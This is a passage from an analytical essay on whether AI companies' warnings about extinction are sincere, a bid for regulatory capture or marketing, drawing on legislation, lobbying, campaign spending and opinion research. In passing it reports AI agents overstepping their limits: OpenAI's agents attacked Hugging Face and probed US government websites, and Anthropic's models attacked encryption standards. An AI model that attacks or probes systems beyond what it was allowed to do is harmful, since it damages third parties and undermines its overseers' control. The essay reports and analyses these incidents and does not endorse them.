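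The paper is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the headlines implied. GPT-3 was not an existential threat, and someone who fears superintelligence can consistently think that a 2022 chatbot needs few rules. Microsoft and Google had made the same argument. The American government also made it a month later, calling risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers "very burdensome" and in some cases impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

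Regulatory capture does not explain the paper well. OpenAI wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to risky purposes, and those companies are mostly its customers. If it had been trying to raise its rivals' costs, it would have wanted duties on other developers of large models. The paper does not show whether OpenAI's warnings were sincere or made for effect.

Altman's remarks in London on 24 May 2023 look worse for him. Eight days after asking the Senate to introduce licensing, and on the day he discussed existential threats with Sunak, he said OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. He may have had real technical objections, but a threat to withdraw is what one would expect from a company that supports regulation in principle and resists it once a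 legislature drafts a specific law.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is weak evidence of a company's motives, because the Act's duties apply to it either way.

### SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

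OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to remove a proposed state agency from the bill and to let the state penalise companies only for causing harm, not for inadequate precautions beforehand. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. On the day of Kwon's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this. Musk called the decision "a tough call" and said California should probably pass the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom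 to sign it, but he vetoed it on 29 September.

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is the best single piece of evidence against the claim that it wanted regulatory capture. The bill would have served that purpose well, because OpenAI could afford to comply and Meta was particularly worried about being liable for what strangers did with models they had downloaded. OpenAI's opposition fits a company that warns for effect, but it also fits a sincere one that wanted Congress to act. OpenAI's later requests to Washington help to decide between these explanations.

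Anthropic's letters are more ambiguous. It asked to drop the state agency, which a company seeking regulatory capture would have wanted to keep as a barrier to newcomers. But it also asked for weaker enforcement against itself, as a company whose warnings were insincere would. Its second letter is modest evidence that its warnings were sincere, because the bill was close to passing and Anthropic could have stayed silent.

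Musk's support for SB 1047 is hard to interpret. The bill would have bound xAI, which counts in his favour. But xAI was behind its competitors, and he was suing one of them, so he had less to lose than they did from a law that slowed everyone.

### Altman's reversal and the override of state laws

After Kwon's letter, OpenAI did not campaign for an equivalent federal law. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary partnership with the government. On 8 May Altman told a Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had proposed licences and safety tests before release.

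If OpenAI had wanted licences to keep out challengers, it should have wanted them more in 2025 than in 2023, because it was richer and had more challengers. Altman may have sincerely changed his mind about the drawbacks of licensing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, and a slow licensing agency could have let Chinese developers pull ahead. But if he believed in the danger and disliked licences, he could have proposed another binding rule, and OpenAI asked for a voluntary one. On this evidence, the 2023 request for licences looks more like a warning made for effect.

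Another explanation fits OpenAI's record at least as well, which is that the company adjusts its requests to whoever holds power. In 2023 Altman addressed senators who wanted rules. In 2025 he addressed a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, who wanted few. By September 2026 the public was alarmed, and OpenAI became the strongest supporter of Senate talks on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. If this explanation is right, OpenAI will ask for stricter rules from the Congress that meets in January, when Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

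Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about state laws from the start. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times and asked for a national transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which he could do without Congress.

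A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have had to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. An AI safety group thought it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since moved to a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place.

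Any company would rather obey one law than fifty, so support for a federal override of state laws proves little by itself about a company's motives. It also matters what the company would accept in exchange. In 2025 OpenAI offered voluntary cooperation, which is consistent with issuing warnings for effect. The Senate draft of 2026 included a duty of care. Accepting that is consistent with sincere warnings, but also with regulatory capture, because the largest companies could most easily afford to comply. The override has become more valuable to AI companies since November, because Democrats will hold 30 governorships after gaining six, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

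### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53. It applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or agreed to federal testing. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, and Newsom signed it three weeks later.

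Anthropic deserves some credit for endorsing SB 53 when its largest competitors did not, but the endorsement required little sacrifice. The company acknowledged that it and several competitors already published safety frameworks like those the bill required. The maximum fine was about 0.02% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was then running at about $5 billion. SB 53 spares small companies, which makes it a poor tool for regulatory capture, though it burdens any large rival that has been careless about publishing its safety plans.

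Anthropic changed its position on New York's RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state assembly member who co-wrote it, disputed this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that version, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

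In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. Given Clark's complaints, the claim about the RAISE Act is generous. Amodei says the company asked for so little because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. He therefore wanted transparency first and binding rules once there was evidence. This reasoning explains both Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047 and its request in June 2026 for mandatory tests and a government power to block releases.

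The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic, because until 2026 the company mostly supported duties it was already fulfilling. The June proposal is different because it would let a government block releases, including Anthropic's. The proposal is therefore some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but weaker evidence than support for a bill about to pass would be.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.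 A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The two networks fought mainly over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him before the Democratic primary in June 2026, and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal election records and puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat the author of an AI law without electing an opponent of such laws. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

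Brockman's donations are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with OpenAI's warnings. He co-wrote the company's 2023 post on governing superintelligence and its appeal of 30 November 2026 for shared limits on AI. Between the two, he was a major funder of a network that attacked a legislator over a safety law that OpenAI supported in its final form. He gave the money personally, so the donations don't establish what OpenAI wanted, but he is the company's second most prominent leader. They favour the view that OpenAI's warnings were for effect. They also count against the view that OpenAI sought regulatory capture, because a company seeking expensive rules would not want its president paying for a campaign against them. Andreessen, who had accused the heads of AI companies of wanting a cartel, also funded the campaign.

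Anthropic supported its public position with money. Sledge reports that it gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go towards elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. The condition may restrict less than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donations on elections. Backing the author of a law that binds Anthropic and exempts small developers is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than of regulatory capture. A critic could reply that Anthropic was already doing most of what that law requires.

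AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and lost the close race on which it spent the most. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money crypto and AI groups spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Election filings may also be incomplete. Bot Mutiny notes that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

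### Pauses and delays

Some AI companies have also restrained themselves without waiting for a law. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and won the public's attention. Anthropic lost a possible head start, and it had little publicity to gain from holding back because few people had heard of it. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. This was a smaller sacrifice because Anthropic could still sell its other models.

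OpenAI paused some of its training in July 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It paused again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

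These pauses went further than anything the law required, but both followed embarrassing incidents. OpenAI may also have given up less than it seemed to. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company in that position can use chips freed from training to serve customers. OpenAI had also launched a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, between the two pauses. Its critics can therefore explain the pauses as damage control. When a reporter asked in September what the AI companies had to gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the pause (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*).

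Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is stronger evidence, because no incident forced it. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of the dozens it moved earlier. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay gave up nearly half of that lead.

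Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, less than two weeks after the company went public. Investors may have expected worse, or thought that a safer model would sell better. Either way, a delay that raises a company's value is not much of a sacrifice for its shareholders. Anthropic's staff had also been pressing for caution. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release.

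Anthropic also adopted a weaker form of the speed limit it wants Congress to impose. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A company might choose the shorter wait because it sincerely wants the rule but fears falling behind rivals that do not wait, or because it wants credit for the rule without most of the delay. If Anthropic supported a law that imposed the full 60 to 90 days on every company, including itself, that would indicate the first motive.

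### Promises the companies loosened

The companies have also weakened or failed to keep some of their safety commitments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superintelligence. In May 2024, as the team broke up, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections. Google had promised in Seoul to be transparent, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing a safety report on the model. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing a safety policy.

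From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its protections were adequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping alone would not help anyone while less careful developers continued. It voluntarily delayed a model nine months later, but it now decides case by case whether to slow down.

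All three hypotheses can explain why a company loosens its promises under competition, but they predict different next steps. A company that warns for effect should be content with the freedom it has gained, while a sincere one should want a law that takes that freedom from every company. Amodei has argued for such a law since June: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A company seeking regulatory capture could say the same, but it should lobby harder for the audits than for the waiting period, which would hurt the leading company most.

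## The charge that the warnings are marketing or a distraction

A company that warns in order to win favourable laws gains nothing until legislators pass them, and they mostly haven't. Critics also make two charges that don't depend on any law. One is that calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which attracts customers and capital. The other is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Richard Seymour made both charges in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), but either could be true without the other. For example, a warning could please investors even if officials ignored it, or take up legislators' time even if it frightened customers away.

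### Danger as an advertisement

The charge that the warnings are marketing grew out of a complaint about technology's critics. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay that later inspired a Vice podcast, *Big Tech wants you to think AI will kill us all*. LeCun (2023) recommended the essay and explained criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology" and feeds on its advocates' hype. The word originally referred to commentators who believed a company's boasts and drew gloomy conclusions from them. By October 2026 its meaning had changed, and Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for technology companies that criticise themselves extravagantly to seem powerful.

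Journalists were already making that accusation when the extinction statement came out. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated its columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power was good marketing for someone like Altman. Merchant expected OpenAI to profit from businesses that bought AI out of fear, according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). An essay in Undark said that a manager who hears that AI might end the world worries mainly about falling behind competitors who use it.

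A warning may promote a product better than a boast. Investors discount a chief executive's praise of the company's own product, but they may discount a warning less because it appears to go against the company's interest. Saying "our technology could kill everyone" also implies that the technology will be extraordinarily capable. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks customers similarly conclude that software able to end civilisation can handle their email. That inference is poor, since a machine can also be dangerous because it misunderstands what people want, which would make it unreliable with email too.

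Critics can make this charge without accusing anyone of lying. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called the extinction statement a bluff, but he also said in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that most of the signatories meant well.

In April 2026 Altman, one of those signatories, made the charge himself. Anthropic had just announced a model it considered too powerful for general release, and Amodei had again warned of a serious employment crisis. Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. He knows how AI companies win customers, but he was describing his strongest competitor, and five months later he endorsed its call to slow down. Anthropic's claim about the model was easier to check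 than a forecast of extinction, because the organisations that received the model could see whether it found real flaws in their software.

The companies' plans to sell shares made people more suspicious. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock listings within a fortnight. An Associated Press report that ABC News carried in September suggested that the warnings might serve the listings and the companies' political aims before the midterm elections. The analysts and former government evaluators it cited thought the companies wanted to look like cautious market leaders when they needed new capital.

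### What the warnings did to sales and investment

Financial analysts gave the charge some support, but opinions differed on how talk of extinction affects investors. In the week Coxon resigned, Peck (2026) asked several analysts about extinction for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P said the subject didn't come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. But the investor Paul Kedrosky said some investors feared the talk would backfire by leading the White House to take a stake in a company.

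To measure the effect, a researcher would usually compare the change in a company's share price after a warning with the change expected from the rest of the market:

effect of the warning = actual change in price − expected change in price

This works only if nothing else important happened to the company at the same time. Nvidia's market value first passed $1 trillion on 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement, but its shares had jumped five days earlier because it forecast much higher sales. Anthropic's 8% rise after Amodei's announcements of 30 November 2026 is just as hard to interpret. The company disclosed its models' attack on encryption standards the same day, and the models' ability may have impressed investors.

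Funding figures have similar problems. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026, weeks after Amodei's 38-page warning. By September it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. But its revenue had also grown greatly. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $183 billion, about 37 times its annual revenue, while $2 trillion was about 31 times its annual revenue a year later. So after a year of louder warnings, investors were paying somewhat less for each dollar of revenue. That doesn't rule out a benefit from the warnings, because the ratio usually falls as a company grows.

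*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks at the industry as a whole. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the paper found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the increase. It suggests that ChatGPT more likely attracted the investment, and that the investment then increased the worry. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has an interest in the question too. The explanation is still plausible, and none of these figures isolates the effect of a warning on investment.

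A warning that pleases one audience can also alienate another.

| Audience | How a warning might help the company | How it might hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | AI looks powerful | Regulation looks more likely |
| Business customers | AI looks necessary, if only for defence | They worry about security failures |
| Consumers | The chatbot looks clever | They dislike and distrust AI |
| Researchers looking for work | The company looks responsible | Some refuse to build something dangerous |
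| Towns near a planned data centre | Hardly at all | Residents have another reason to object |

Public dislike of AI is already costing the industry money. Only 26% of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll that Axios cited in March 2026. Opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025, and voters in one Missouri city removed half the council over a $6 billion project. Several company heads privately told Axios they feared a movement to ban AI. People also blame AI for lost jobs and higher electricity bills, so it is unclear how much of this hostility comes from the extinction warnings, but the warnings are very unlikely to have reduced it.

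The companies' paid advertising suggests they don't think fear of extinction sells chatbots. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. In the commercials he describes, AI organises book clubs and helps with children's fan letters. The warnings may still be aimed at investors, who can profit from a product without liking it.

A company that used danger as marketing would also choose its dangers carefully, talking about future superintelligent machines rather than current ones that ignore instructions. Mark Malek, an investment officer whom Peck interviewed, worried much less about the end of humanity than about an operational or security failure. By that standard, OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had attacked Hugging Face was bad marketing. Sean O'Kane, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, thought such incidents looked more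 like a loss of control than carefully packaged publicity, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of a TechCrunch discussion. However, OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing the attack, since Hugging Face could have announced it.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a more general version of the marketing charge. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers, but the paper argues that claims about human-level AI last longer because they concern an undefined future and nobody can check them yet. This describes the warnings of 2023 quite well. It fits those of September 2026 less well, because Amodei gave a period of six to twelve months for a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment such claims attract.

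### The harms that critics want discussed

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until her disputed departure in 2020, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and her colleagues answered the pause letter in March 2023 and recirculated their answer when the extinction statement appeared. They argued that AI's harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical dangers distracted the public and regulators from biased algorithms, stolen data, poorly treated workers and energy use.

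Part of their complaint is that such warnings make companies seem less to blame. Someone unfairly refused a loan by a bank's software can complain to the bank or sue it, but if the danger is a future machine that escapes everyone's control, the company that builds it begins to look like another potential victim. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru also doubts the motives of people who praise AI's potential, invest in it and then warn that it is dangerous. Critics add that when the debate is about hypothetical machines, the few people who build them get most of the speaking time.

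Sarah Shoker's criticism carries extra weight because she led OpenAI's geopolitics team. She told the Associated Press that the public was again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, and that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The AP report also lists uncontrolled hacking among the subjects that companies would rather avoid. That claim doesn't fit Amodei, who gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. It fits better with surveillance and the environmental impact of data centres, which neither his reasons nor the extinction statement mentioned.

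Kayser-Bril, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in April 2026, argues that AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy. Cigarette makers responded to evidence of present harm by asking for more research, while AI companies respond by talking about greater future harms, which makes present ones seem small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made. He points out that technology companies still use the older method elsewhere. In a March 2026 trial over whether social media is designed to be addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube said the evidence was too weak to blame the products. He doubts that the company heads planned the new strategy at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that talking about future harms worked.

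The argument depends heavily on the European Union's AI Act, which legislators were negotiating in 2023 and which Kayser-Bril says the companies saw as a threat to their profits. If the warnings were meant to weaken the Act, they failed at first. Negotiators kept the rules on present harms, such as discrimination in hiring, and added duties for the largest models. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, while the duties for large models took effect on time. This fits Kayser-Bril's argument, but the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties also addressed a present harm by banning apps that make fake nude images of real people. Companies had also been complaining about the cost of the high-risk rules, which explains the delay without the warnings about extinction.

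Kayser-Bril's comparison with Elon Musk is weaker. He writes that in 2013 Musk promoted the hyperloop, an imaginary system of passenger capsules, to derail California's plan for a high-speed railway, and that Musk succeeded. But California started building the railway in 2015.

### Testing the distraction charge

The best test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants were split into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines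 in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should have rated present harms lower.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on | Scale | First measurement | Third experiment |
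|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (no clear effect) |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (no clear effect) |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made AI seem more capable of those harms too. Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The result then narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not replicate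 it.

People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people. Concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health, while years of campaigning on extinction had not produced a lasting public movement. If these findings are right, the extinction story was a poor way to distract the public, which cared more about the other subjects all along.

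*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, went further than the Zurich result supports when it concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes more cautiously said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The study's participants saw five headlines once, and they may respond differently to years of news coverage or to the events of 2026.

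Participants were also free to rate bias and extinction as equally serious, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

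### Legislators' time and money

For a legislature, what matters is whether the warnings increase the total attention that AI receives:

attention to present harms = total attention to AI × share spent on present harms

Suppose a committee holds four hearings on AI a year, all about present harms. If the warnings persuade it to hold ten, half of them about catastrophe, present harms get five, one more than before. If it still holds four and gives half to catastrophe, present harms get two. The share of hearings about catastrophe therefore doesn't show whether the warnings drew attention away from present harms. An observer would also need to know what the committee would have done without the warnings.

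Legislators' decisions give little sign that the warnings seriously distracted them. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI fakes, but it has passed no law on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several California laws on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, and that Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and jobs as well as the most powerful models. Critics can fairly reply that Congress might have done more about discrimination or surveillance if nobody had been talking about extinction, though it had passed little on those subjects before 2023 either.

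Britain's summit at Bletchley Park is a better example for the critics, because a summit has a limited number of sessions and Sunak had chosen catastrophic risk as its theme. US Vice President Kamala Harris objected in a speech in London on the summit's first day, arguing that a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. The summit gave her a large audience for her concerns about present harms, though she raised them on her own initiative and outside the programme.

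Swoboda and colleagues concede that a funder with one grant to give may have to choose between removing prejudice from the data that companies use to train AI and stopping a future system from escaping control, because the first may do little to help with the second. Other measures, such as outside audits and liability for harm, help with both. Experts also don't divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about future catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025–2030. The top three answers were all present harms that could become catastrophic: weapons and cyberattacks (27%), the concentration of power (24%) and disinformation (22%).

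### Distrusting the speaker and checking the danger

Both charges are about the companies, but people outside the leading AI companies have given the same warning. When the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, it stressed that philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists had signed it. These signatories had no AI to sell, though some of them also knew little about AI. The computer scientists who signed did have something to gain, because the argument in Undark's essay applies to researchers too, and people who say their field could end the world are also saying that it is important. Still, a professor would gain far less in status or grants than a company would from a trillion-dollar share sale.

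The largest technology companies also mostly played down the danger. If fear of extinction were such good marketing, Jensen Huang should have been among the first to use it, since Nvidia profits from almost everyone's spending on AI. A defender of the marketing charge could answer that OpenAI and Anthropic had to impress investors to survive, while Nvidia and Meta already made large profits. That explains Altman's and Amodei's warnings fairly well, but not why Hassabis signed the same statement, since Google had owned and funded DeepMind since 2014. It also doesn't explain why some founders expressed these fears before they had companies or products to promote.

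None of this rules out that marketing played a part, and about a quarter of Americans suspect it did. As with regulatory capture, though, a selfish motive makes a warning weaker evidence without making it false. A burglar-alarm salesman tells every household that burglaries are rising because it helps him sell alarms. A sensible listener learns nothing about burglary from him and checks the police figures, rather than assuming the street is safe because he earns a commission.

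*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) responds to a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. The editors had written that the spectre of all-powerful AI encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation, and had urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, thinks they needed much stronger evidence to dismiss the danger, because the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a rough upper limit for AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, which he puts at about one in ten million.

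Under Price's principle, discounting the warnings for exaggeration may change little. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Suppose a sceptic thinks commercial motives have inflated that figure a thousandfold and cuts it to 0.01%. With eight billion people alive, that is still an expected loss of 800,000 lives, and a thousand times the risk that Price would accept.

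Jones objects that Hubinger's figure has no evidence behind it. If so, dividing it by a thousand produces another number without evidence. Anyone could demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price acknowledges this problem and answers that people should consider who is raising the alarm and how much they know, but this helps less when the experts work for the companies. Someone who rejects Hubinger's figure still needs an estimate from somewhere else, though, and an estimate of zero would also need evidence. Three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Jones wrote that none of the dangers the industry predicted, including loss of control, had come to pass.

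Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) argues that AI is dangerous even though the companies warning about it can't be trusted. The group campaigns against surveillance and the military use of AI, so it cares about the harms that Shoker says are being neglected. Its director, Evan Greer, said that people can't really trust anything the companies' billionaires say, but should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. She wants strict laws that hold the companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevent future harm, without protecting the largest firms or damaging open-source AI.

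Greer wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected instead of the companies. But those experts have little information about the most advanced models because, as Axios pointed out in September, the companies use them for weeks before anyone outside can. People who think the warnings are a sales pitch therefore have as much reason to want independent evaluators inside the companies as people who believe the warnings.
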